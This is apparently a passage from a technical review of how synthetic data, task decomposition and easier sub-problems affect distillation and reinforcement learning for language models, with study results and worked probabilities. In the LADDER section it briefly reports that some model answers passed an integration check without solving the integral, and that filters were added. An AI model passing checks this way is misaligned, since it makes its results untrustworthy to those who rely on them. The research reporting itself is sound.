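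Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent form matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment, mixing some swapped records into the valid ones lowered accuracy, but using mostly swapped records raised it again. It isn't clear why the maze and maths results differ so much. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder maths problems need longer chains of dependent calculations, which make the content of the trace more important. Both experiments also kept the correct final answers, so they test tolerance of irrelevant reasoning and provide little evidence about wrong answers.

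### Where wrong examples still do harm

Learning how to work through a problem is not enough when the task depends on facts the student doesn't know. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. After training, the student's most common answer across 64 attempts was correct on 84.4% of questions, up from 74.7%. But the share of its reasoning steps that another model judged to contain factual errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The share in the teacher's solutions was 17.3%.

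The increase also appeared on questions that the student got right both before and after training, and a clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same ordering. Most of the newly correct answers were already the student's second most common choice. So training helped the student choose between answers it was already producing, and taught it to write like an expert without giving it the knowledge to get the details right.

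These errors arose even though most of the teacher's steps were correct. If the teacher's facts were wrong, a student that didn't already know the right ones could not correct them. The similar scores that Yu and colleagues got from training on right and wrong science solutions offer little reassurance, because they measure final answers, not whether the claims in the reasoning are true.

Labels are risky because they don't include any solution steps. When GPT-4o called a cubic curve a sigmoid, the wrong word was all the student could learn from that example.

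Output formats have the same problem. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the students could already write complete lists, so they had little to learn from the correct part of each faulty example. The error also came at the same point every time. Wrong maths solutions are different because the students had a lot to learn from the correct steps, and the errors came in different places.

The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues counted how often students made one particular error, while the studies of wrong solutions mostly counted correct answers. A student whose score rises from 7% to 26% could still have learned a mistake its teacher makes repeatedly, and nobody could tell from the overall score alone.

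## Why does splitting a hard task help the teacher write correct examples?

Right solutions matter most when a single slip spoils the answer, but a teacher that attempts a hard problem in one go may almost never write one. *Decomposition* gets around this by splitting the task into smaller tasks that the teacher can do and combining the answers. If the combined answer is right, the developer can add it to the dataset as one ordinary example, with the original problem as the prompt. (A developer can also train the student on the smaller tasks, but that raises different issues.)

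### Ten steps at 90% each

Suppose a task has ten steps, the teacher gets each one right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The teacher then gets all ten right in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). Giving each step its own prompt lets the developer check that step before the teacher starts the next one, though the split alone doesn't change the 35% figure.

If the check is perfect and the teacher gets up to three attempts at each step, a step fails only when all three attempts are wrong, which happens 1 time in 1,000. The chance of completing the whole task is then 0.999¹⁰, or 99%.

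Most checks are imperfect. Suppose this one passes every correct step but misses one error in five, and the teacher retries until a step passes. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 90 are right and pass, 2 are wrong and pass, and 8 are wrong and rejected. An accepted step is therefore right 90 times out of 92 (97.8%), and ten accepted steps are all right about 80% of the time.

Retries don't help if the teacher makes the same mistake every time. If each step has a 10% chance of being one that the teacher always gets wrong, the chance of getting every step right stays at 35%, even if the check catches every mistake.

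| How the teacher works through the ten steps | Chance that the whole task is right |
|---|---|
| No checks | 35% |
| Perfect check, up to three attempts per step | 99% |
| Check that misses one error in five, retry until accepted | 80% |
| Perfect check, three attempts, half of the errors recur every time | 60% |
| Perfect check, three attempts, all of the errors recur every time | 35% |

If the teacher keeps making the same mistake on a task, a perfect check rejects every attempt, and the developer can discard the task instead of recording a wrong answer. But a check that misses errors at random will eventually accept the mistake if the teacher submits it often enough, so limiting retries is safer.

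A developer could also retry the whole task and check only the final answer, as in ordinary rejection sampling, but this takes many more steps. If a task has 37 steps and the teacher gets each one right 90% of the time, its pass rate is about 2%, the same as for the hard problems in the earlier worked example. The teacher would need about 50 full attempts, or roughly 1,800 steps, to solve the task once. With a perfect check after each step, it would need about 41 steps, because each retry repeats only the step that failed.

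### Voting instead of checking

When nothing can check a step, the teacher can attempt it several times and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

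The team's system, MAKER, used a separate model call for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.9 and an answer wins with a lead of three votes, voting gets one step right 99.86% of the time and ten steps in a row right 98.6% of the time. With a lead of eight votes, it would complete the 20-disk puzzle without an error about 98% of the time. MAKER used relatively small, non-reasoning models to solve this puzzle of more than a million moves with no errors.

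Throwing out badly formatted responses also helped MAKER, because a formatting mistake can be a sign that the reasoning is wrong too. So did giving each call only the information it needed for one move. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a model becomes less reliable as its own earlier output fills the context, so splitting a task can make each step more accurate as well as making it possible to correct errors.

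Voting would still select a mistake that the teacher makes most of the time, such as GPT-4o's sigmoid labels. The team also knew the steps in advance, and an ordinary program can solve this puzzle. So MAKER is good evidence that a teacher can keep errors from building up over a long task, but it offers little guidance on how to find the steps in a task that nobody has solved.

### Iterated amplification

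*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train models on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a transit system. The method, *iterated amplification*, trains a model on answers assembled from the answers to smaller questions. It assumes that a person who can't answer the whole question can still break it into useful subquestions.

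It involves an expert, H, and a model, X, with four processes running at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks a series of subquestions. X answers them, and H combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers.
3. This imitator works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X trains on those questions and final answers, without the subquestions.

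At first X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer without help. Once X can answer those, its answers can form parts of the answers to slightly harder questions, which it then learns to answer too. The teacher is the imitator working with X, and the student is X alone, so the teacher improves whenever the student does.

One of the five test tasks used a table that sends each of 64 items to another item. The question might be where an item ends up after 13 moves. The expert asks X which item it reaches after six moves, then which item that one reaches after six more, and looks up the last move in the table. X can answer the six-move questions because it learned to do so earlier from questions about three moves. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

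X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. Learning to split these questions was much easier than learning to answer them. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

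Nobody gave X the correct final answers, so its errors could build up. If it were right 99% of the time on the simplest questions, and each harder level needed two correct answers from the level below, its accuracy four levels up would be about 85%. In the experiments, accuracy fell only slightly with each level. Some of the splits also included checks. In the shortest-path task, the procedure tested whether a proposed next point was connected to the current one, and returned a question mark when the answers didn't fit together.

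Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks were artificial. A hand-written program took the place of the human expert, so the experiments don't show whether people can split messy real questions. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that the expert will ask. But the method can work even if the split is inefficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one, their answers are good enough to train on.

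### Folding many steps into one

As in iterated amplification, the developer usually wants the student to answer the original question in one pass, which takes less compute and time than repeating the whole procedure.

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) describes a typical procedure that a student can be trained to do in one step. The teacher uses one prompt to split a task into branches, others to solve each branch separately, and a last one to merge the results. To judge which of two chatbot answers is better, for example, the branches might be accuracy, clarity and relevance. The developer runs the procedure on many pairs of answers and keeps only the pairs and the verdicts. Without an answer key, the developer can run it several times on each pair and keep only the cases where the verdicts agree. The student then learns to go from the pair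 straight to the verdict. This method is sometimes called System 2 distillation, after a term from psychology for slow, deliberate thinking. The teacher and the student can be the same model.

Dropping the steps is risky when the student needs them to work out the answer. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem, checked the agreed answer against a key, and trained single models on the results. In a pilot study, students trained only on the final answers generalised poorly. The team therefore kept the reasoning from the debates, especially passages where a copy corrected a mistake after criticism.

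The resulting students did 4.8% better on average than a single model without this training, and slightly worse than the full debate. They gained about 4–6% on the kinds of problems they had trained on, but only 1–3% on others. The gains were smallest on medical questions, which depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. Extra reasoning traces did not help by themselves. The most reliable method used another model to score each step and rewarded the student for good ones.

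Splitting a problem can also provide hints. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model breaks a problem into sub-questions, and a second model's solutions are more likely to be correct when it uses them as hints. The second model then trains to write those solutions from the problem alone, since it won't have hints when people use it.

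Folding doesn't guarantee that the student will be as accurate as the procedure. A student that still has to write out ten steps, each with 90% accuracy, is back to getting all ten right only 35% of the time. To do better, it has to become more accurate at each step or find a different way to solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues allow for the second, because their model isn't given the subquestions during training and can treat the problem as a whole.

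### Dividing the work of writing a dataset

Developers can also split the job of writing a problem. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents CHASE, a system that does this in two ways.

One method for writing questions about long documents splits the work within each example. A model invents a person who needs information, such as a student in New York looking up the rules on renting. It then writes a question and an answer with several points, assigns the points to different documents, and writes the documents. It also writes answers to similar questions and mixes them in as distractions. A second model checks that no distraction helps answer the real question, and that the documents contain every point of the answer and no other relevant information. Each of these checks is much easier than answering the question from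 the full set of documents.

For coding problems, CHASE first builds a shared pool of short functions and runs each one to make sure it works. For each problem, it then draws some functions from the pool and asks the model for a larger function that uses several of them. The problem is to write that larger function, given a collection of files in which the useful functions are scattered among irrelevant ones. Each function in the pool can be used in many problems but needs to be checked only once. However, a faulty function that passes the check can cause errors in many problems.

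### Building a problem around its answer

CHASE also avoids the failure described earlier, in which a problem too hard for the model that wrote it is either dropped or given a wrong answer. It starts from an answer, or from an easy problem with a known answer, and builds a harder problem around it.

For a maths problem in CHASE, the model starts with an easy problem whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. It then writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and the question is how many Jill has. The combined problem never states that Jack has 4 pens, so a solver has to work that out first. The answer, 12, becomes the hidden starting point for the next continuation. Several other models check each new continuation separately, and if any of them rejects the answer, CHASE discards that continuation and tries again.

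By the earlier arithmetic, a model that gets each link right 90% of the time would solve a ten-link problem in only 35% of attempts. But it can know the answer without solving the whole problem, as long as it has ten correct links, each checked while that link was still an easy problem. The hypothesis-testing pipeline described at the start got its answer key in a similar way.

The best of 15 models scored about 40–60% on the three CHASE benchmarks. When Patel and colleagues instead prompted a model to make existing problems harder, the resulting problems contained significant errors and were easier to solve than those in CHASE. But they built CHASE for testing models rather than training them, so the scores don't show that a student would learn more from such data.

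Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained students in *ChartVerse*, whose pipeline makes questions about charts. It draws each chart by running code, so the code contains every number in the picture. A model writes a short script that calculates something from those numbers, and running the script gives the answer. The model then writes a question to match. As a check, it has to answer the question from the chart's code and get the same result as the script.

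The team compared this with simpler methods by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each:

| Training data | Average score on chart benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.9 |
| Questions and answers written from the image | 56.5 |
| Questions and answers written from the chart's code | 56.8 |
| Answer calculated first, then the question | 57.4 |
| Answer calculated first, keeping only questions of medium difficulty | 57.8 |

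Calculating the answer first added 0.6 points over writing from the code, and selecting by difficulty added another 0.4. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough that chance could explain part of them. Most of the improvement, 2.6 of the 3.9 points, came from the simplest method.

A larger student, with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.5 after fine-tuning on traces from its 30-billion-parameter teacher, slightly below the teacher's 62.9. Reinforcement learning on difficult questions then raised the student's score to 64.1. The teacher was often wrong on these questions, but training could use the calculated answers to reward the student for being right.

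A script can calculate the answer but doesn't provide the reasoning that leads to it, so Liu and colleagues still needed the teacher to write traces. They gave it three attempts at each question and dropped the questions it always failed or always solved. This again removed the hardest questions, even though their answers were known. The method also works best for questions with a definite numerical or logical answer, because a script has to calculate it.

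### When the parts don't add up

Some tasks don't split cleanly, and a model can get every part right but the whole wrong. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which a model got about 40% of the full questions wrong even when it had answered all their sub-questions correctly. That figure comes from 2022 models, but the problem is general. If combining the parts fails 40% of the time, checking the parts perfectly cannot raise the success rate above 60%.

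Errors can also arise when one part of a split task passes its work to the next. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a pipeline of models with different roles solved 45% of a set of school maths problems when they passed messages in JSON and 82% when they used plain text, with the same model and roles in both cases. The JSON version did about 30 points worse than asking the model to solve the problem directly. Having one model draft an answer and then revise it solved 86.2%, more than either pipeline, and used far fewer tokens than the plain-text one.

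One reply is that a bad split can be repaired. Reppert and colleagues, at the research organisation Ought, started with a simple split, ran it on papers with known answers, found the step that failed, and improved that step by splitting it further or giving it more context. Then they repeated the process. On test papers, their final versions beat less finely split baselines on three tasks:

- On describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%.
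- On judging whether participants had followed their treatment, it rose from 53% to 70%.
- On answering questions about language-processing papers, it rose from 38% to 69%.

These gains are large, but a person had to find each fault and needed correct answers to do so. That effort is easier to justify for thousands of similar examples than for a few unusual ones.

### Splits that ignore the solver

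A task can be split logically into steps that the teacher still can't do. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, studied this with two small models, a splitter that proposes the next intermediate result and a solver that writes the code to reach it.

In one task, a program has to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], which it can do by subtracting 2 from each number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The first step should give [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A splitter trained to imitate reference splits proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which matches in three of the five places. Ordinary training counts this as nearly correct. But no available operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the original list would have to become different numbers.

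The team kept this imitation training but added a reward for intermediate results that made the solver more likely to write the correct code. On one set of list-processing tasks, the two splitters compared as follows:

| Splitter | Matches the reference result | Solver then writes the correct step | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Also trained against the solver | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |

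The new splitter agreed with the reference much less often but was more useful. Its advantage disappeared on text-editing tasks with a fixed order of steps, where both splitters solved 94.1%. This suggests that the gain came from choosing between possible splits, not just from extra training.

When the team supplied the reference splits directly during testing, the solver completed 94.7% of the list tasks, far more than with either splitter. But a splitter can't reliably reproduce those splits on new tasks, and a split that is almost right may be useless. With the solver-aware splitter, the solver also completed some tasks that it could not complete with the reference splits.

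In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the method also did better, with 69 of 200 tasks solved compared with 61 after the same amount of ordinary training, but the team ran the experiment only once. The method needs correct programs for training and a new splitter for each new solver. As a simpler precaution, someone building a dataset can measure the teacher's pass rate on each kind of step and change the split where that rate is low.

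Some of the benefit attributed to splitting may come from running the code after each step. In *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025) removed the splitter from an earlier system and called the solver repeatedly, running its code and giving it the result each time. This worked nearly as well as the original system on most kinds of task. The version with the splitter was clearly better on programs longer than those in the training data, where a teacher is most likely to need help.

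### One model with the same budget

Systems that split a task usually generate more text than a single attempt, so they may do better only because they use more compute. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this by giving both approaches the same limit on reasoning tokens. A single model could use all the tokens in one attempt. In the sequential system, a planner split the question into steps, which shared the tokens equally. Other systems solved subtasks in parallel or had models debate.

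The questions required several linked facts, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. These are average scores for four models on two sets of questions:

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

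The single model matched or beat the others on average, except at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate often did better than the single model on the harder questions.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that one part of a split system passes to the next. The messages are produced from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer:

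I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. So a perfect reasoner would never do worse with C than with M. In practice, a summary may leave out a detail that a later step needs.

Real models are not perfect reasoners, however. The starting position in Towers of Hanoi contains all the information needed to work out every move, but models still failed with more than a few disks. Tran and Kiela also found that the single model lost its advantage when they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. The sequential system then did better, perhaps because working in steps helped it separate useful information from noise.

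The systems in their test also had no tools, so nothing outside the models could check a step before the next one began. That check is the part of splitting that matters most in the ten-step example. Without it, splitting leaves the success rate at 35%, and the handovers may lower it further. One long attempt is therefore usually a better use of the same tokens when a developer can't check the steps. If a program can check them, the 37-step example takes about 41 steps with splitting and about 1,800 without.

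## Does it help to train the student on the smaller tasks?

The smaller tasks can also serve as training examples, and a teacher is more likely to get them right. But a student trained only on the parts often can't put them together. In the most direct comparison, such a student did worse than one trained on whole problems, even though most of the whole-problem solutions ended in wrong answers. Smaller tasks have worked better alongside whole problems, or as practice for a student that can't yet solve the hard ones.

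### Correct parts against flawed wholes

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, took hard maths problems with known solutions, mostly at the level of competitions and college entrance exams. They had GPT-4o-mini split each problem and its solution into two or three subtasks, each with its own solution. They then removed subtasks that were badly posed, took fewer than three steps or nearly repeated the original problem. This left 42,274 hard problems, with solutions averaging 13 steps, and 67,328 subtasks, with solutions averaging six.

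To imitate teachers of different ability, the team also collected a wrong solution to every problem and subtask. They then built datasets with between 0% and 100% wrong solutions, in steps of 10 percentage points. They first trained the student, Llama-3-8B, on easier maths, then trained a separate copy on each dataset and tested each copy on five sets of hard problems.

The students trained on whole hard problems consistently did better than those trained on subtasks. When 90% of the answers in their training data were wrong, they still scored about 11 points higher on MATH, and 17 points higher on questions from China's college entrance exam, than students trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers. On several tests they also outscored students trained on subtasks with no errors. Errors also mattered less in hard problems. Across the error rates, the best and worst MATH scores were 4.6 points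 apart for hard problems and 9.4 points apart for subtasks.

In one of the paper's examples, the subtask leaves out the harder part of the full problem, which is finding the common difference d of an arithmetic sequence. The sequence starts at 1, and its first, second and fifth terms form a geometric sequence. The solver has to turn this into an equation, (1 + d)² = 1 + 4d, to find that d is 2. The subtask states that d is 2 and asks for a formula for the nth term, so a student trained on it practises the formula but never has to find d.

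The amount of text may also explain some of the gap. The subtask solutions contained only about 400,000 steps in total, compared with 550,000 for the hard problems, even though there were more subtasks.

### How much of each solution is wrong?

As in the experiments with wrong traces, a wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. He and colleagues therefore compared teachers that gave wrong answers about equally often but differed in how bad their reasoning was. They read 60 wrong solutions from each teacher and counted the faulty steps. They counted a step as faulty if its logic was wrong or it was unrelated to the steps before it, but not if it was sound and only used a wrong number from an earlier step.

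| Teacher | Wrong final answers in the data | Faulty steps in wrong solutions | Student's score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 45% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.8% | 30.2% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 29% |
| Command-R, August 2024 | 87.7% | 40.0% | 33% |
| Command-R, March 2024 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 15% |

The student trained on data from the August version of Cohere's Command-R scored 12 points lower than the student trained on GPT-4o-mini's data, although the Command-R data had slightly fewer wrong answers. The student trained on the March version's data scored 30 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's student, and it did worse than students trained on subtasks on four of the five tests. So training on flawed whole problems is better than training on correct parts only when most of the steps in the whole problems are sound.

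The table is good evidence that faulty steps matter, but a teacher's share of faulty steps doesn't fully predict its student's score. GPT-3.5-turbo had a smaller share of faulty steps than the August version of Command-R, yet its student scored lower. The teachers also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write. The paper is inconsistent about whether the wrong solutions credited to GPT-4o-mini came from that model or from the stronger GPT-4o. A cleaner test, which the team leaves for later, would add faulty steps to one teacher's solutions.

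Faulty steps also can't explain why training on whole hard problems worked better than training on subtasks. A wrong solution to a hard problem had about 1.4 faulty steps out of 13, and a wrong solution to a subtask had about 1.1 out of six. Each mistake therefore affected a larger share of a subtask solution, which may be why errors did more damage in the subtask data. But about 9% of all steps were faulty when 90% of the hard solutions were wrong, compared with about 2% when 10% of the subtask solutions were wrong. Students trained on the hard problems still did better, so those problems must have had another benefit, most likely practice at choosing and connecting the steps.

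### Mixing hard problems with their parts

Adding subtasks to the hard problems helped a little. With fully correct subtasks, the average score on the five tests rose from 32.9% to 35.2% when 20% of the hard solutions were wrong, from 35.4% to 36.0% when half were wrong, and from 33.6% to 35.6% when 80% were wrong.

These gains are no larger than the noise in the experiment. The student trained only on hard problems scored 2.5 points higher when half of their solutions were wrong than when a fifth were, and there is no clear reason why more errors would help. Still, adding subtasks also did better than the other alternatives. With half of the hard solutions wrong, the student averaged 36.0% with added subtasks, 34.6% with added rephrased copies of the hard problems, and 33.0% after training twice as long on the original data.

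Adding subtasks only partly makes up for bad full solutions in the training data. A student trained on both subtasks and the full solutions that the March version of Command-R wrote for hard tasks scored 24.6% on MATH, compared with 15% for those solutions alone and roughly 34% for subtasks alone. If a teacher gets most of its steps wrong, a developer may get a better student by leaving out the teacher's full solutions.

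All of these splits relied on having the correct solution. GPT-4o-mini only had to divide that solution into parts, which is much easier than splitting a problem that nobody has solved. A teacher that usually fails the problem could miss a necessary part or write a subtask that it also can't solve. The subtasks in this study were therefore probably better than such a teacher would produce. This makes their poor results compared with whole problems more convincing, but the gains from mixing may be smaller in practice.

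### Easier problems as a way in

Easier problems help most in reinforcement learning, where the student learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little or no improvement from training directly on problems that a model had failed 64 times. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a student that always failed a graph-search task did not learn it with several improved training algorithms, but learned it once the data included easy versions of the task.

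These easier problems don't have to be parts of the hard one. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) sorts helpful "stepping stone" problems into five kinds, and only one is an intermediate step. The other four have smaller numbers, cover a special case, require a general formula or use the same method in a different setting.

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) used such problems to teach integration to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that acted as its own teacher. They began with ten integrals and had the model write about 500 variants of each. They requested ten variants per prompt and suggested three to five changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. The model then wrote easier variants of those variants, going three levels deep.

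The paper gives one path down such a tree, in which the function to integrate changes as follows:

1. Original: (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1)
2. Level 1: x²/(x⁴ + 1)
3. Level 2: 1/(x² + 1)
4. Level 3: 1/x²

The example also shows that the model was unreliable at making problems easier. The original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which is the level 2 variant, and the level 1 variant is harder than either. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended, and about 8% were effectively unsolvable. These variants wasted computing time but did not put wrong answers into the training, because the model earned a reward only for solutions that passed a check.

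The check needs no answer key. If the model proposes F as the integral of f, a program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and takes an interval of width 0.1 around each. It compares the change in F across each interval with a numerical estimate of the area under f, and accepts the answer if the two agree to within 1% on all five intervals. Some of the model's answers passed without solving the integral, such as those that returned the integral sign unsolved, so the researchers added filters for these.

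After training on the easier variants, the model solved 82% of 100 test integrals, up from 1%. A model trained on only the ten original integrals never got above 3% and soon fell to zero. The improvement is too large to be luck, but the comparison exaggerates the value of easier problems, since one model had about 5,000 problems to practise on and the other had ten. The researchers also chose test problems that the untrained model couldn't solve, so its starting score was low by design.

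A 7-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way improved from 50% to 73% on the 20-question 2025 qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee. The 3-billion-parameter model still had trouble with integrals that required combining several techniques. It had learned individual techniques from the variants better than how to combine them.

Too many easy versions can also weaken a dataset. In *Ladders of Thought*, Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026) rewrote school maths problems by replacing some given facts with a conclusion drawn from them, so that each rewrite needed one step fewer. They counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. A small student averaged 28% on five tests after ordinary distillation, 46% with up to three rewrites of each problem, and 43% with all of them. Most of the gain was on tests of simpler arithmetic. On GSM8K, the source of the training problems,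 the student with all the rewrites improved by only about 3 points.

The order of the examples also matters. In the same study, training from hard problems to easy ones worked worse than training from easy to hard or in random order. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had students learn prerequisites before the topics that depend on them. Replacing this order with a random one lowered a small Qwen student's score from 55.8% to 51.7% on GSM8K and from 15.5% to 13.8% on MATH.

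A student can benefit from easier problems without training on them. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model writes easier problems related to a hard one and keeps those it answers consistently. A copy of the model then acts as the teacher in on-policy distillation, with the solved easier problems in its prompt, while the student's prompt contains only the hard problem.

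This raised Qwen3-8B's average on five maths benchmarks from 43.6% to 66.3% without long reasoning, and from 76.1% to 79.2% with it. Giving the teacher correct solutions to the hard problems produced smaller gains, but those students trained on much shorter attempts. With the same settings on a Gemma model, the two methods gave about equal results, even though the first needs no answer key.

### Building new hard problems from new parts

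*MagicBeanStalk*, a 2026 paper by Lu, Kumar and colleagues, uses the parts to make whole problems for the student. The team started with about 78,000 maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. For about 88% of them, all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, so those problems provided no contrast between good and bad attempts for reinforcement learning.

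To make more useful problems, the team used the following procedure:

1. A group of strong teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, tries to solve a problem. The team drops it if none of them reaches the known answer.
2. A teacher splits the solved problem into as many as three easier ones, each with a worked solution.
3. A weaker model that has failed the original problem sees the solved parts and tries again. The team keeps the split only if the model's success rate rises, and otherwise asks for another split.
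4. The team splits the parts in the same way, to a depth of three levels.
5. A teacher writes new, harder versions of the smallest parts and combines them into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
6. The team keeps the new problem if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct answer that finishes within the length limit.

The third step removes splits that are logical but useless. In a separate experiment with 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had always failed, the team showed it one easier problem with its solution. The model then solved the original problems in 46.9% of attempts. Luck can explain little of this, since simply retrying another set of failed problems succeeded 1.7% of the time.

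The team then trained gpt-oss-120b on different datasets and compared its average on eight maths benchmarks, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.2% |
| The full collection | 62.3% |
| Existing problems that the model sometimes solved | 67.0% |
| New problems written directly from existing ones | 66.8% |
| New problems built from new parts | 69.8% |

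These datasets differ in size, but building from parts also did better in a smaller experiment with equal numbers of problems. On four competition tests, the model scored 69.2% when trained on problems built from parts, 63.9% when trained on problems written directly from the originals, and 65.3% when trained on the originals. When a teacher wrote a new problem directly, it often changed only the numbers or the setting.

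Part of the gain probably comes from learning to finish within the limit. With 32,000 tokens per answer, training raised the model's average on the eight benchmarks only from 75.9% to 77.4%. However, its score on a much harder set of 47 competition problems rose from 16.2% to 27.1% with the same limit, so it also got better at difficult problems.

Lu and colleagues also retested gpt-oss-120b on about 1,250 problems that it had failed in all eight attempts. After training on problems built from parts, it solved 25.0% of these original problems at least once in eight new attempts, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model and 23.2% for the model trained on directly written problems. So on this test, building problems from parts had little advantage over writing them directly.

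In finance, the method turned 340 expert questions into about 14,200 training problems and raised a small Qwen model's score on one benchmark from 32.4% to 39.3%. But the teachers have to solve each original problem before it can be split, so the method helps a student catch up with its teachers and does little about problems the teachers can't solve.

### When must the student see the parts combined?

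*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that practice on single steps usually wasn't very effective, although simple arithmetic suggests it should be. In the earlier ten-step example, training that made each step 99% reliable instead of 90% would raise the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 90%.

The tasks involved data structures, so a program could check the answers exactly. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might be to make that insertion, then delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The team trained one copy of a small Qwen model on single-step tasks and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps.

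Training on single steps brought small gains on combined tasks that repeated one operation, and little or no gain on those that alternated insertions and deletions. On tasks that combined separate branches of work, the student's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer, even though it did almost perfectly on the individual steps. Training on combined tasks substantially improved accuracy on those tasks, and usually on the single steps as well.

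Errors build up over a long task, and the team points out that a student in the middle of one also meets situations that the single-step examples may not cover. The 90% and 99% figures hold only if a step is as reliable in the middle of a task as it is on its own.

Ordinary instructions show a similar pattern. *Chain-of-Instructions* (Hayati, Jung et al., 2025) joined simple requests into chains, such as writing a title for a text and then translating it. On two-step chains, a Mistral student scored 39.7 after training on 13,410 single instructions, 60.4 after training on 2,993 chains, and 70.8 after training on both. The score measures how closely the student's wording matches a reference answer. It probably overstates the gap, because the reference includes the results of both steps, and a student trained only on single instructions had not learned to write out both results.

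There is less agreement on whether the student needs worked examples of combining skills or can learn to combine them by trial and error. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)). But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a student that had all the individual skills made no progress with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts unless it had already trained on worked examples with two parts.

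The student needs the smaller skills, but learning them separately may not teach it to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small model fine-tuned on each of two skills did not combine them reliably. Reinforcement learning could teach it to do so, but only if it already had both skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the skills from a model's reinforcement learning data. Putting them back as isolated examples did not carry over well to longer combinations, while putting them back inside combined examples did.

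Training on subtasks is most likely to be enough when the student can already combine the parts and lacks only one of them. A developer can test this by giving the student correct answers to the parts and asking it to finish the whole problem. If it succeeds, practice on the missing part may be all it needs. If it fails, more subtasks are unlikely to help, and the student needs to practise on whole problems.

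## What does a stronger teacher change?

If the teacher always gets one step wrong, splitting the task won't produce a correct example. The developer may need a stronger teacher, either a different model or a further-trained version of the same one.

A stronger teacher solves more problems, so the dataset gains correct examples, including some for problems that the weaker teacher never solves. It may also improve the data by writing better reasoning for problems that both teachers can solve.

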